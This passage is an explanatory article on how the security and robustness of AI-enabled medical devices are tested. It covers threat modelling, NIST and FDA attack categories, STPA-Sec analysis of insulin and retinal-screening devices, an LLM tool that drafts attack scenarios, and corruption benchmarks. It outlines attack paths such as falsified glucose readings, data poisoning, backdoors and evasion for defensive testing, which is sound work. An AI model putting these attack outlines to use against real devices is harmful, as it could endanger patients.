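# How the Security and Robustness of AI Medical Devices Are Tested

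## What an AI medical device is and what its security tests measure

An AI-enabled medical device is a regulated medical product, either hardware or software, whose medical function depends at least partly on a trained model. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns an algorithm found in example data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some of these devices mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, while others look for irregular rhythms in a heart trace or calculate an insulin dose. In a security test, testers try to find out what someone could deliberately do to such a device. In a robustness test, they measure how well the device performs when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or on purpose.

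Companies sell the software in two forms. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms for them. "Software as a medical device" can run on a general-purpose computer or phone; the paper's example is d-Nav, which predicts insulin doses. "Software in a medical device" comes bundled with hardware from the same company, as with GI Genius, a module that picks out lesions during an endoscopy. A company that sells both hardware and software can test the exact combination of processor, operating system and model that a hospital will use, while a company that sells only an app has to allow for phones it has not tested. Bundled software may still rely on another company's hardware. GI Genius, for example, takes its pictures from an endoscope camera that a different company may have made.

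The definition leaves out some uses of AI that are closely related to medical devices. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Coley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, mentions hospitals that use language models to write visit reports and manufacturers whose programmers use AI to write ordinary device code. Either use could affect a patient, but a pump that contains no trained model is not an AI-enabled device, even if an AI system wrote part of its code.

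### How many there are

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology. Cardiovascular devices were the second-largest group, with 154. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), this version of the list dates from 4 September and covers decisions up to 29 June. On 30 September 2025, Chase and colleagues found 1,357 entries, of which 1,039 were in radiology, so the list has grown by 257 while radiology's share has hardly changed.

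These totals are approximate. The FDA finds devices for the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries and classifications, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. It also adds older devices late. For 2025, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported 331 authorisations from the March 2026 version of the list, while Mesko reported 335 from the September version. Mesko also reports that no device on the list yet uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or produces images.

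Radiology's share is a poor indicator of where patients are harmed. Mitra and colleagues found relatively more adverse-event reports (reports of harm or malfunction sent to the FDA) for devices in cardiology, neurology, and clinical chemistry, which includes glucose management. Many glucose and heart monitors run on a patient's own phone, with no clinician watching, and accept data from several brands of peripherals.

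### One reading on its way through a device

When a person with diabetes uses a dosing app like d-Nav, a sensor under the skin or a finger-prick meter measures their glucose level. As Mitra and colleagues describe, either the patient types the reading into the app or a linked meter sends it through the cloud, meaning a company's remote servers. Software then prepares the reading for the model. This preprocessing typically includes converting units, matching the value to earlier ones by time and dealing with gaps.

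The model takes the prepared series and produces a dose. It may run on the phone or on a remote server. The patient and the physician each see the dose on a separate screen. The patient injects, the glucose level changes, and the cycle starts again with the next reading.

A mammogram goes from the X-ray machine over the hospital network to an image archive. Software then rescales the image and passes it to the model, whose output appears on a radiologist's screen as a mark or a score. The radiologist can compare the mark with the image and disagree with it, while the patient at home usually has only the number. Automated insulin delivery has even less of a check, because a controller commands the pump directly. Mitra and colleagues note that the systems of this kind on the market in 2025 did not use machine learning, though they expect later ones to.

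If someone changes the glucose value before it reaches the app, every later part can work exactly as its maker intended and still produce a dangerous dose. An attacker therefore does not have to break into the AI-enabled device, and a test of the model alone would miss the problem.

### What an attack can damage

Security specialists classify the damage by which of three properties it affects. One is confidentiality, which means that only people with a right to information can get it. In a membership inference attack, which Chase and colleagues list as a common attack, the attacker works out from a model's behaviour whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If the data came from an HIV clinic, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

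Integrity means that the data, code and model contain no unauthorised changes. Loss of integrity is the most direct route to physical injury. For example, a falsely high glucose reading can lead to an insulin overdose, which can be fatal.

Availability means that the device works when someone needs it. If an attacker locks a hospital out of its treatment-planning data, a patient may miss a radiotherapy session even though the attacker has changed no diagnosis.

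Sensitivity and specificity are two measures of a program's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the program correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. Suppose a program reads 1,000 head scans, 100 of which show bleeding. If it flags 90 of those 100, its sensitivity is 90%. If it clears 855 of the 900 scans without bleeding, its specificity is 95%.

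Suppose a tester now alters all 100 scans that show bleeding, trying to make the program miss each one, and it misses 73. Its sensitivity under attack has fallen to 27%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker sought, so it means little unless the report states which scans count as attempts. If all 100 altered scans count, the rate is 73%. But the program had missed ten of those before they were altered. Of the 90 it had read correctly, the attack worked on 63, or 70%. Dividing the same 63 by the full 1,000 scans would give a misleading 6.3%.

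### Typical disturbances and the worst one

Robustness also has two versions, and a device can do well on one and badly on the other. Here, x is an input, y is the correct answer, f is the model and δ is a disturbance added to the input.

To test ordinary robustness, testers draw δ from the disturbances a device meets in practice, such as sensor noise, patient movement or a different scanner, and measure how often f(x + δ) = y on average. To test adversarial robustness, they fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the test allows the attacker, and count an input as safe only if f(x + δ) = y for every δ within that budget.

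A model's average accuracy under random disturbances can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. Suppose one in 10,000 possible disturbances to a scan changes the model's answer from "bleeding" to "clear". The model's average accuracy on that scan is then 99.99%, and a tester who tries 100 disturbances at random has about a 1% chance of finding the one that causes the error. An attacker searches for that disturbance, often using the model's own responses to guide the search, and if the attacker finds it, the scan counts as a failure in the worst-case measure.

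Adversarial testers can't try every δ, so they run the best attack they have. If it succeeds, it reveals a weakness, but if it fails, a better attack may still succeed later. Unless a mathematical proof covers every δ within the budget, a published adversarial score is best read as an upper limit on the true score.

### Benchmark, penetration test, clinical validation

A benchmark is a fixed set of data, disturbances or attacks, with rules and scores, that testers use to compare a device with other devices or with its own previous version. The comparison depends on using the same material for every test and on the device not changing in use. Chase and colleagues distinguish locked models, which finish learning before release, from adaptive models, which keep learning in use. The maker of a locked model can number its versions and run each against the same test set. The researchers warn that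 this check may be lost with an adaptive model, and that signs of an attack may then go unnoticed.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a product to find out what an attacker could do with it, such as read the records, change a setting or replace a file. It mainly produces a list of findings, whereas a benchmark produces a rate. Testers can only attack what they have permission to attack. Many devices now rely on cloud services that other companies run, and Chase and colleagues point out that manufacturers may find these hard to test and have to follow rules of engagement when they do. If a test finds no problems, that result applies only to the parts the testers could reach.

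Ordinary software flaws and model errors also behave differently under test. A tester can usually reproduce a coding error with the same input and trace it to particular lines of code, but a model's error may not trace to any line. Some models also give different outputs for identical inputs, so one run establishes little. These are good reasons to want error rates for the model and specific findings for the software around it, and to distrust a report that substitutes one for the other.

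Clinical validation tests whether a device performs as its maker claims for the patients and conditions it is meant for. Little public evidence of this kind exists. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from enrolment. Three devices were evaluated on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

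The usual route to market helps to explain this. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 listed devices came through the 510(k) pathway. Sebastián A. Cajas Ordóñez, a co-author of the outcomes analysis, explains in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that 510(k) clearance means a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, not that patients do better with it.

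In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper describing a possible two-stage evaluation for generative AI devices, with non-clinical "device benchmarking" followed by "clinical confirmation". According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first stage would cover clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and how well performance carries over to new settings. The second could range from a retrospective test on real patient data to a full prospective study. The FDA paper is not guidance and is not binding.

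Even good pre-launch evidence can become unreliable, because a device may behave differently in another hospital or on other patients. For this reason, ECRI, a non-profit that evaluates medical equipment, has an FDA contract to track AI-enabled devices in US hospitals (ECRI, 2026).

It is harder to establish how often manufacturers assess security. Mitra and colleagues read the public summaries and concluded that for over 65% of devices, the manufacturer either gave no information about its method of security risk assessment or used one the researchers considered inadequate. No summary before 2014 mentioned such an assessment. These findings are worrying, but the FDA cautions that the summaries leave out most of what an application may contain, so some of the missing assessments probably exist in files that outsiders cannot read.

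### Attacks that have happened

Conventional attacks have already hit the services behind medical devices. Attackers used ransomware, malicious software that typically encrypts data so that the attacker can demand payment, against the cloud services of Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment. Chase and colleagues report that the attack affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. It spread so widely because so many clinics depended on one supplier. This was an attack on availability, and attacks like it require no knowledge of any model.

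The evidence for attacks on the model itself is weaker. Mitra and colleagues cite a study that found 993 vulnerabilities across more than 966 medical devices, 160 of them with publicly available exploit code. The count doesn't show how many of these vulnerabilities anyone has used against a patient. They also examined 15 AI-enabled devices and judged 11 susceptible to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds a device altered readings or images. They reached that figure by manually reviewing the models, the connected equipment and its known flaws, without attacking the 11 devices.

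In an analysis of adverse-event reports on devices with machine learning, over 80% of the events involved data acquisition, meaning the device received no data or wrong data. Because data acquisition already fails in ordinary use, it is a sensible place to test, though these events are not evidence of attacks.

None of this confirms or rules out that an attack on a device's model has harmed a patient. Such a case could be hard to recognise. Chase and colleagues observe that there is often too little information to understand why an AI made a particular error. A falsified glucose reading may also look much the same in an incident report as one from a failing sensor.

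## Who might attack, and through which part of the device

Incident reports rarely reveal attacks on models, so testers have to decide what an attacker might try. They record this in a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can reach, and what harm could follow. Without one, a team could spend months testing small changes to the pixels in scans and miss that anyone on the clinic's network can replace the whole file.

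The team first identifies the assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting. For an insulin-dosing app, these include the glucose readings, the model, the recommended dose and the patient's health. The team then draws the device with everything that connects to it and marks the trust boundaries, the points where data passes from something the manufacturer doesn't control into something it does. A glucose reading crosses a trust boundary when it moves from another company's meter into the app. A socket on the casing is also a trust boundary. In HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, lawyers write that companies are often surprised when the FDA asks about products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port.

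Next the team describes an attacker, such as someone who wants a particular patient to overdose, knows nothing about how the model works, and can get within Bluetooth range. The team then traces a path from that person's starting point across the boundaries to a hazard, which is a state of the system that can injure someone. In this example, the hazard is a large recommended dose when the patient's glucose is already low.

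The last entry is a test. For this threat, testers could send falsely high readings to the app over a Bluetooth link in a laboratory and record how often it recommends a dangerous dose or rejects the readings. If nobody can think of a test, the threat is probably described too vaguely, as in "a hacker compromises the AI".

### People with a motive

*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 articles on the security of healthcare AI and describes who might attack it. Patients seldom have access to the systems themselves, but with remote care they increasingly supply their own data. A patient might want a false negative to avoid the stigma of a diagnosis, or a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list.

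Clinicians can run a model as often as they like and choose its inputs, so a dishonest one could manipulate the output to justify unnecessary treatment. The US Department of Justice charged 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other professionals, over healthcare fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. The charges show that people with legitimate access can have a motive, although Chang and colleagues cite them as examples of insurance fraud, not of attacks on a model.

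A company that hosts the model in its cloud may hold the training data and the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers usually treat such a company as "honest but curious", meaning it runs the model correctly but may look at data it shouldn't. Insurers can gain or lose a lot of money depending on a model's output, but they have little access to the model, so they would probably need a partner to attack it. Criminals usually lack access to the model too, but they know the common weaknesses of hospital image archives and old operating systems, and can use these to install ransomware or steal records.

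Most of these people want money or privacy. An attacker who wants to injure one particular patient requires a different test, because a single large false reading at the wrong moment may be enough to cause an overdose, whereas a fraudster needs many small changes over months that nobody questions.

### What an attacker can know and control

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals correspond to the three properties that security specialists use (confidentiality, integrity and availability), except that the taxonomy groups breaches of confidentiality under "privacy".

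Each capability corresponds to a part of a medical device or its supply chain. A hospital that contributes scans to a training set has some control of the training data. Someone who can replace a model file, or send malicious updates to a model that several hospitals train jointly, controls the model. Control of the source code includes control of the free third-party libraries that many programs depend on. "Testing data control" means altering the inputs that a finished model receives in use, for example at the camera or glucose meter. An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

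Vassilev and colleagues also list a "label limit", which applies when an attacker can add scans to the training set but can't choose whether they are labeled "cancer" or "clear".

Some attacks require more than one kind of access. To use a backdoor, an attacker must typically control both the training data, to plant the hidden behaviour, and a later input, to trigger it. If the threat model assumes control of only the camera, the attacker cannot plant a backdoor but could still alter an input to cause a wrong answer, which is called evasion.

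In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about these and may only be able to send queries to the model. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the parameters, or data similar to the training set.

MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, instead groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as gathering information, getting in or causing the final damage. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional hacking. NIST's categories help a team decide which kinds of attack to consider, while ATLAS is more useful for writing out one attack from beginning to end. An analysis of a medical device usually has to include conventional techniques as well, because the attacker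 may have to get into a clinic's network before reaching any model. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave conventional attacks to other taxonomies.

### The FDA's seven AI risks

In January 2025 the FDA issued nonbinding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Its cybersecurity section names seven AI risks for manufacturers of connected devices to address, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. The list includes both attacks and failures that can occur without an attacker.

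| Risk in the FDA draft | What happens | Closest NIST class | Can it happen without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone puts false or altered records into the data | Poisoning | No |
| Model inversion and stealing | Someone uses the model to infer details of its training data, or copies the model | Data reconstruction; model extraction | No |
| Model evasion | Someone alters an input to get a wrong output | Evasion | No |
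| Data leakage | Sensitive data gets out | Privacy attacks, if the data comes out through the model | Yes |
| Overfitting | The model learns quirks of its training data | None | Yes |
| Model bias | The model does worse for some groups of patients | None | Yes |
| Performance drift | Performance changes as patients, equipment or practice change | None | Yes |

Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, another law firm summary, defines data poisoning (the first row) as deliberately injecting inauthentic or maliciously modified data. A hospital that accidentally mislabels 500 scans may damage a model just as badly, but it hasn't poisoned the data under this definition.

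Data leakage can result from an attack or an accident. An attacker might extract patient records through the model, or an employee might leave a storage folder open to the public. Machine-learning researchers also use the term for a separate problem, in which test cases get into the training set and inflate the model's test score.

NIST's taxonomy covers only failures caused by an adversary, so it leaves out overfitting, bias and drift. The FDA draft explains how these arise in ordinary development. A model can learn features that are specific to the study data and unrelated to the disease. If, in the training set, patients from one demographic group were more likely to be ill, the model may treat group membership as a sign of illness. Later, changes in the patient population or in disease patterns can reduce its accuracy.

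Attackers can make all three worse. Someone with control of the training data could add records that strengthen a false link between a demographic group and a disease. Overfitting can make it easier to discover who was in the training set, since an overfitted model tends to give more confident predictions for records it was trained on. The FDA draft also advises manufacturers to watch for missing values and duplicate records as causes of declining performance, and an attacker with access to the data pipeline could introduce both. A test that finds worse performance in one group of patients therefore can't establish whether anyone caused it on purpose. To find out, investigators would need records of where the training data came from and who changed it.

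### Treating the device as a control loop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) starts with a possible injury to a patient and works backwards to the attacks that could cause it. A manufacturer can't identify those attacks from a list of attacks alone. The method comes from a school of safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on something and receives signals about that thing's state. If a signal is false, the controller can cause harm even when it follows its rules exactly.

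Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, divide the method into five steps, which are easiest to follow with insulin:

1. The analysts name the losses that nobody will accept, such as a patient's death.
2. They identify hazards that could lead to those losses. One is insulin entering the body while glucose is low.
3. They list the control actions, the instructions that pass round the loop. The app recommends a dose, and the patient or a pump delivers it.
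4. They work out when each action becomes unsafe. A dose that suits a glucose level of 250 mg/dL is dangerous at 70 mg/dL, so the recommendation is unsafe if the app receives 250 when the true level is 70.
5. They set constraints that keep the hazard from turning into a loss. The app might, for instance, have to ask for a finger-prick test before recommending a large dose on a reading that conflicts with recent ones.

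The fourth step produces the list of signals to test. The glucose value is the obvious one, but a correct value with a false timestamp could also cause an overdose if the app treated an old high reading as current. A missing record of the last injection could lead the app to recommend a second dose too soon.

The method also changes how serious some weaknesses appear. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) considers a glucose meter whose readings an attacker can change and a phone whose data an attacker can only read. The phone holds the patient's meal times, carbohydrate intake and latest insulin dose, which an attacker can use to invent glucose readings plausible enough for the app to accept. Assessed separately, the phone looks like the smaller risk, and the teams that assess the two products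 may never meet because the products usually come from different companies.

According to Hallajiyan and colleagues, manufacturers can generally manage the first three steps with their own clinical knowledge, but the last two require cybersecurity expertise that many medical developers lack. The diagram also has a practical limit, because a manufacturer can't always know in advance which combination of devices a patient will use. Dreamed Advisor Pro, a diabetes app that Elnawawy and colleagues examined, works with nine models of continuous glucose monitor and with any approved ordinary glucose meter.

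### A retinal camera with an old computer

IDx-DR is a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Elnawawy and colleagues write that version 2.3 gets its photographs from a Topcon NW200 camera, which comes with a computer running Windows 7. They found no known weaknesses in the camera, but Windows 7 has several, including one that the vendor decided not to fix because it assumed most users would move to Windows 10. Medical equipment often stays in service for years without routine security updates.

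The program's developers had considered confidentiality, integrity, availability and malware, but their published assessment of the program left out the camera, and much of the risk is where the camera connects to the program.

The assets in a threat model for this product are the photographs, the screening result and the patient's sight. The main trust boundary is between the camera's old computer and the program that grades the photographs. Suppose an attacker wants people with retinopathy to be graded as healthy, and has access to the clinic's network but knows nothing about the AI model. The attacker could go through the camera's computer to alter the stored photographs. If the program then grades an altered photograph as healthy, the patient may not see an eye specialist in time.

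This calls for two tests, done by different people. Penetration testers, with permission, try to reach the camera's computer in a typical clinic installation and change a file on it. Another team, working with a laboratory copy of the program, assumes that the attacker has succeeded. This team gives the program altered photographs of diseased eyes and counts how many the program clears, still refers or rejects.

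The altered set should include photographs of other people's healthy eyes as well as subtly changed images. An image quality check may reject a dark or blurred picture, but it would not reject a sharp photograph for showing the wrong person. To catch that, the program would need to confirm that the file came from this camera, for this patient, without changes. A digital signature added inside the camera could do this. A signature added by the old Windows computer would give much weaker protection, since the attacker may control that computer.

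Hallajiyan and colleagues identify the camera as the NW400, not the NW200. A different camera may come with a different computer and operating system, so a manufacturer would have to check what its customers have installed before deciding how urgent the Windows 7 problem is.

### How many devices have the same problem

In 2025, Mitra and colleagues, from a research group centred on the University of British Columbia, reported that 11 of 15 devices were susceptible. The group's 2024 paper, by Elnawawy and colleagues, describes 20 devices. The two papers use different lists of devices and count different things.

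For the 2024 list, the researchers chose 20 devices from 13 of the FDA's medical specialties. They took equal numbers of standalone programs and programs bundled with hardware, and included devices for both hospitals and homes. They then searched research papers and public databases for known weaknesses in the sensors and cameras that work with each device. They found at least one weakness for nine devices and none for four. The other seven use no sensor or camera from another company.

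Twelve of those 20 devices are also among the 15 in the 2025 table. The other three, Dreamed Advisor Pro, the Dario glucose system and MammoScreen, are new. Six of the 12 already had a weak sensor or camera in 2024. Two more, d-Nav and WellDoc BlueStar, counted as vulnerable in 2025 because the researchers now included weaknesses in the Android phone system and in a cloud service. The three new devices bring the total to 11. The rise from 9 of 20 to 11 of 15 therefore reflects a broader definition and a different selection of devices, and is not evidence that devices became less secure.

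Neither figure is an estimate for all authorised devices, because the selection was not random and favoured products with enough public documentation. The four devices outside the 11 aren't necessarily safe, since they all use Bluetooth, the internet or both.

The evidence on the models themselves is even weaker. Manufacturers often don't disclose which algorithm they use, so the researchers sometimes had to guess from similar products. For WellDoc BlueStar, the 2024 paper lists a neural network, while the 2025 paper lists a decision-tree method as a best guess. The researchers then looked for published attacks on the known or guessed type of algorithm. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that finding such an attack does not prove that the product is vulnerable.

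The survey is more convincing about how an attacker could reach a device. Some weaknesses can only be used from nearby, such as one in a brand of portable heart monitor that requires the attacker to be within radio range. Others can be used by anyone who can reach the device over the internet. A hospital can guard against the first kind by restricting who gets near the device, but it can't prevent the second by disconnecting IDx-DR and many of the other products, because they need the internet to work.

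### Automating the search for attack paths

Manual surveys like these are slow, and new weaknesses appear every week. Hallajiyan and colleagues built SAMD to automate the parts of STPA-Sec that need security knowledge. An analyst supplies a diagram of the device and its documents. SAMD picks out the technologies mentioned in them, such as Wi-Fi or an operating system, and looks up the ten most recent weaknesses for each in a public database. It uses a language model, GPT-4o, to judge which of these could let someone feed false data to the device, and to write an attack scenario for each relevant weakness, from gathering information to the effect on the patient.

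The researchers tried SAMD on five authorised products: d-Nav, IDx-DR, a bone density program, an embryo assessment program and a camera system that measures pulse and breathing. SAMD retrieved 165 weaknesses and marked 57 as relevant. The researchers checked those 57 by hand and found that 36 were relevant, which gives the reported precision of 63.2%. At that rate, an analyst would discard roughly one suggestion in three.

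Precision doesn't measure how many relevant weaknesses the tool missed. The researchers checked 22 of the 108 it had rejected and found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, there could still be about a dozen mistakes among the 108. The limit of ten recent entries is a bigger concern. Of the 36 confirmed weaknesses, 35 dated from 2025, and the search could easily miss an old flaw in Windows 7 that the clinic's computer still has.

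The researchers report 95.3% accuracy for the attack scenarios. They first compared three language models by hand on five scenarios and chose GPT-4o, which got 96.2% of its steps right. For the full set of 36 scenarios, they used two other language models as judges and counted a scenario as correct only if both accepted every step. The 95.3% is the average of the scores for five products, four of which scored 100% while IDx-DR scored 76.5%. But IDx-DR accounted for 17 of the 36 scenarios. Counting every scenario equally gives 32 correct out of 36, or about 89%.

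Both figures measure whether two language models found the scenarios consistent with the documents. Nobody carried out the attacks. The inputs are also worth checking, because one of the five hand-checked examples pairs IDx-DR's "Linux operating system" with BlueKeep, a 2019 flaw in Windows. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend a final human review, which these results support. SAMD looks useful for making a first list of attack paths that a manufacturer might otherwise overlook, but its accuracy score is not evidence that any of the five products can be broken into.

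### Which attackers are realistic

Many published attacks on medical models assume that the attacker has the model's parameters and can make precise changes to its inputs. Few people who would want to deceive a device probably have that access. Anyone who controls the computer between a camera and a model also has simpler options, such as substituting a healthy patient's photograph or encrypting the disk and demanding payment.

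Research has not focused on those simpler options. Chang and colleagues found that 43.8% of the studies they surveyed dealt with adversarial inputs for evasion, while only 8.2% dealt with availability, which the ransomware attack on Elekta damaged. Image diagnosis accounted for 41.1% of the research and the prediction of disease risk for 2%.

Vassilev and colleagues accept that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and that black-box attacks are the most practical. They defend white-box tests as a way to examine the worst case and evaluate defences. This is a good reason to run them, because a defence that works only while the attacker doesn't know about it may fail as soon as an employee leaves or someone copies the software. The manufacturer already has the model, so it can run the test without breaking in. But a 90% success rate in a white-box test doesn't show how likely an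 attack is, and a report that gives only that number will mislead a hospital deciding what to fix first.

Strong assumptions about an attacker's access are reasonable for some people. A cloud provider may well have white-box access, and a clinician can query the model all day. Elnawawy and colleagues assumed a more limited attacker in their experiment on a glucose prediction model. That attacker doesn't know the model's structure but can alter readings over Bluetooth and read the other data on the patient's phone. Such an attack is possible, but it requires two separate break-ins aimed at one person. Opportunities are more common in hospitals. Mitra and colleagues cite an FBI notice that about 53% of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals have known critical weaknesses.

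For most connected devices, the best starting point for testing is an attacker who can change the inputs but knows little about the model. White-box results are still useful if the test report gives them separately.

Language models can now supply some of the skill an attack requires. Hallajiyan and colleagues say that tracing a weakness through to patient harm takes knowledge of machine learning, system security and medicine, which few people combine. They estimate that a person needs about ten minutes to outline an attack for each relevant weakness, while SAMD, their tool based on a language model, needs 12 seconds. For IDx-DR, they put the total at five and a half hours by hand and about three minutes with SAMD. Their per-item times for SAMD add up to nearly nine minutes, but SAMD is much faster either way. The tool relied on public documents and a model that OpenAI released in 2024, and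 attackers in 2026 can use more capable models.

This is evidence about planning, not successful break-ins. The researchers instructed the model to leave out working attack code, and an outline can sound right and still fail on real equipment. A language model also cannot put someone within Bluetooth range of a patient. Even so, a manufacturer can no longer rate a threat as unlikely just because thinking of it would take expertise in three fields. It is safer to assume that attackers have read every public document about the device and can plan competently, and to estimate likelihood from what they would have to reach.

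## Tests against ordinary noise, new scanners and new patients

An AI-enabled device can also fail when nobody is attacking it, for example when a patient moves during a scan, a laboratory changes how it stains tissue, or a hospital buys a scanner from another company. To find out how much such changes affect the device, testers either alter existing images or collect new ones from hospitals and patients whose data were not used to train the model.

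Researchers use the word "robust" for much more than this. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses found in 274 publications into eight concepts. Four concern problems a finished device may face: disturbed inputs, missing data, data from new settings and adversarial attacks. The other four mostly concern development: wrong labels in the training data, outcomes with too few examples, the choice of features, and the choice of model and training settings.

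One publication could cover several models or concepts, so the reviewers counted combinations of model and concept, 526 in all. Disturbed inputs made up 27% of them and outcomes with too few examples only 3%. Missing data came up mainly in work on clinical records. The reviewers searched for terms such as "robust" and "noise", so they will have missed some studies that use "stability" instead. They ran the search in March 2023, so they will also have missed almost all work on the newest general-purpose models. Even so, "robust" is used with eight meanings, and a manufacturer's claim that its product is robust is uninformative unless the manufacturer says what it is robust to.

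### How to disturb a test set

A corruption benchmark measures how far a model's performance falls when its inputs get worse in known ways. It takes five steps:

1. Testers choose disturbances that happen in the clinic. For chest X-rays these might be wrong exposure and sensor noise, and for tissue slides air bubbles, stain deposits and poor focus. Heavy file compression can affect any image.
2. They set severity levels for each disturbance, usually five. Brightness, for example, might rise from 1.1 times the original at level one to 1.9 times at level five.
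3. They run the model on a fixed set of good images with known answers, which gives the clean score.
4. They apply every disturbance at every level to copies of the same images, and run the model again.
5. They compare the new scores with the clean one.

The correct answers normally stay the same, because blurring a scan doesn't change whether the patient has a tumour. If the disturbance rotates or stretches a scan, testers have to rotate or stretch the correct outline in the same way.

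Testers who simulate missing values must also decide where to put the gaps. Deleting a tenth of a day's glucose readings at random leaves short gaps that software can easily fill. Deleting the same number in one block removes more than two hours of data and could hide the whole rise in glucose after a meal. Balendran and colleagues cite work that tested random gaps, non-random gaps and the complete loss of one input.

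In the loss calculation, E₀ is the model's error rate on clean images, and E₁ to E₅ are its error rates at the five levels of one disturbance. R₀ to R₅ are the same rates for a reference model, which testers include because some disturbances are harder than others.

Absolute error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) ÷ (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅)

Relative error = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] ÷ [(R₁ − R₀) + … + (R₅ − R₀)]

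Suppose a model gets 10% of clean images wrong, and 12%, 15%, 20%, 28% and 35% at five levels of blur. The reference model gets 20% of clean images wrong, then 22%, 25%, 30%, 38% and 45%. The model's five error rates under blur add up to 110, and the reference's add up to 160, so the model's absolute error is 69% of the reference's. Subtracting each model's clean error rate at every level leaves a total of 60 for both, so the relative error is 100%. The model is better at every level, but blur raises both models' error rates by an average of 12 percentage points. A hospital choosing between products will care more about the absolute figure, while a developer trying to make a model less sensitive to blur needs the relative one.

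### MedMNIST-C and twelve kinds of picture

In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) applied these formulas to 12 public collections of medical images from nine types of imaging, choosing the disturbances separately for each collection. Skin photographs got black corners, like those caused by the instrument's round lens, and stray characters, like those a camera prints on a picture. Breast ultrasound images got speckle, the grainy pattern that scattered sound waves produce. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each diagnosis so that a model can't score well by always giving the most common answer.

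They tested five well-known image networks, with the oldest, AlexNet, as the reference. The figures are averages over all 12 collections.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with disturbances | Points lost | Relative error (AlexNet = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 | 166 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 | 148 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 | 114 |
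| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 | 60 |

Four of the networks are within two points of each other in accuracy on clean images, but the disturbances reduce one network's accuracy three times as much as another's. Someone choosing by accuracy on clean images would pick VGG16, even though ViT-B/16 scores six points higher on the disturbed images.

VGG16 has a worse relative error than AlexNet in the last column, even though it lost less accuracy. This is probably because the researchers calculated a ratio for each disturbance and then averaged the ratios. If a disturbance hardly affects AlexNet, the divisor is tiny, so a modest loss in another network produces a huge ratio. A report that gives only the ratio can therefore rank models differently from one that gives the loss in accuracy.

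Di Salvo and colleagues also tested whether training a network on disturbed images improves its performance on them. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random positive case above a random negative one. When training included every disturbance in the test, AUC on the disturbed images rose by 9.2 points. When the researchers left the category of disturbance being tested out of training, it rose by 4.0 points, hardly more than the 3.9 from a method that wasn't designed for medicine. More than half of the gain therefore came from training on the test's own disturbances, so a manufacturer's report should state whether the developers did this.

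### ROOD-MRI and the outlines of brain structures

Many devices outline a structure on a scan to measure its volume. *ROOD-MRI* (Boone, Biparva and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for this task on brain MRI. Its models outlined the hippocampus (which is important for memory), the fluid-filled ventricles, and white matter lesions (bright spots that become more common with age and vascular disease). The researchers scored each outline by its Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their sizes. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

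The benchmark has 11 disturbances at five levels each, including noise, changes in contrast, lower resolution, patient movement and "ghosting", in which movement produces faint repeated copies of the head. Its loss formula does without a reference model. If D₀ is the average clean Dice score and Dₛ the average at level s, then

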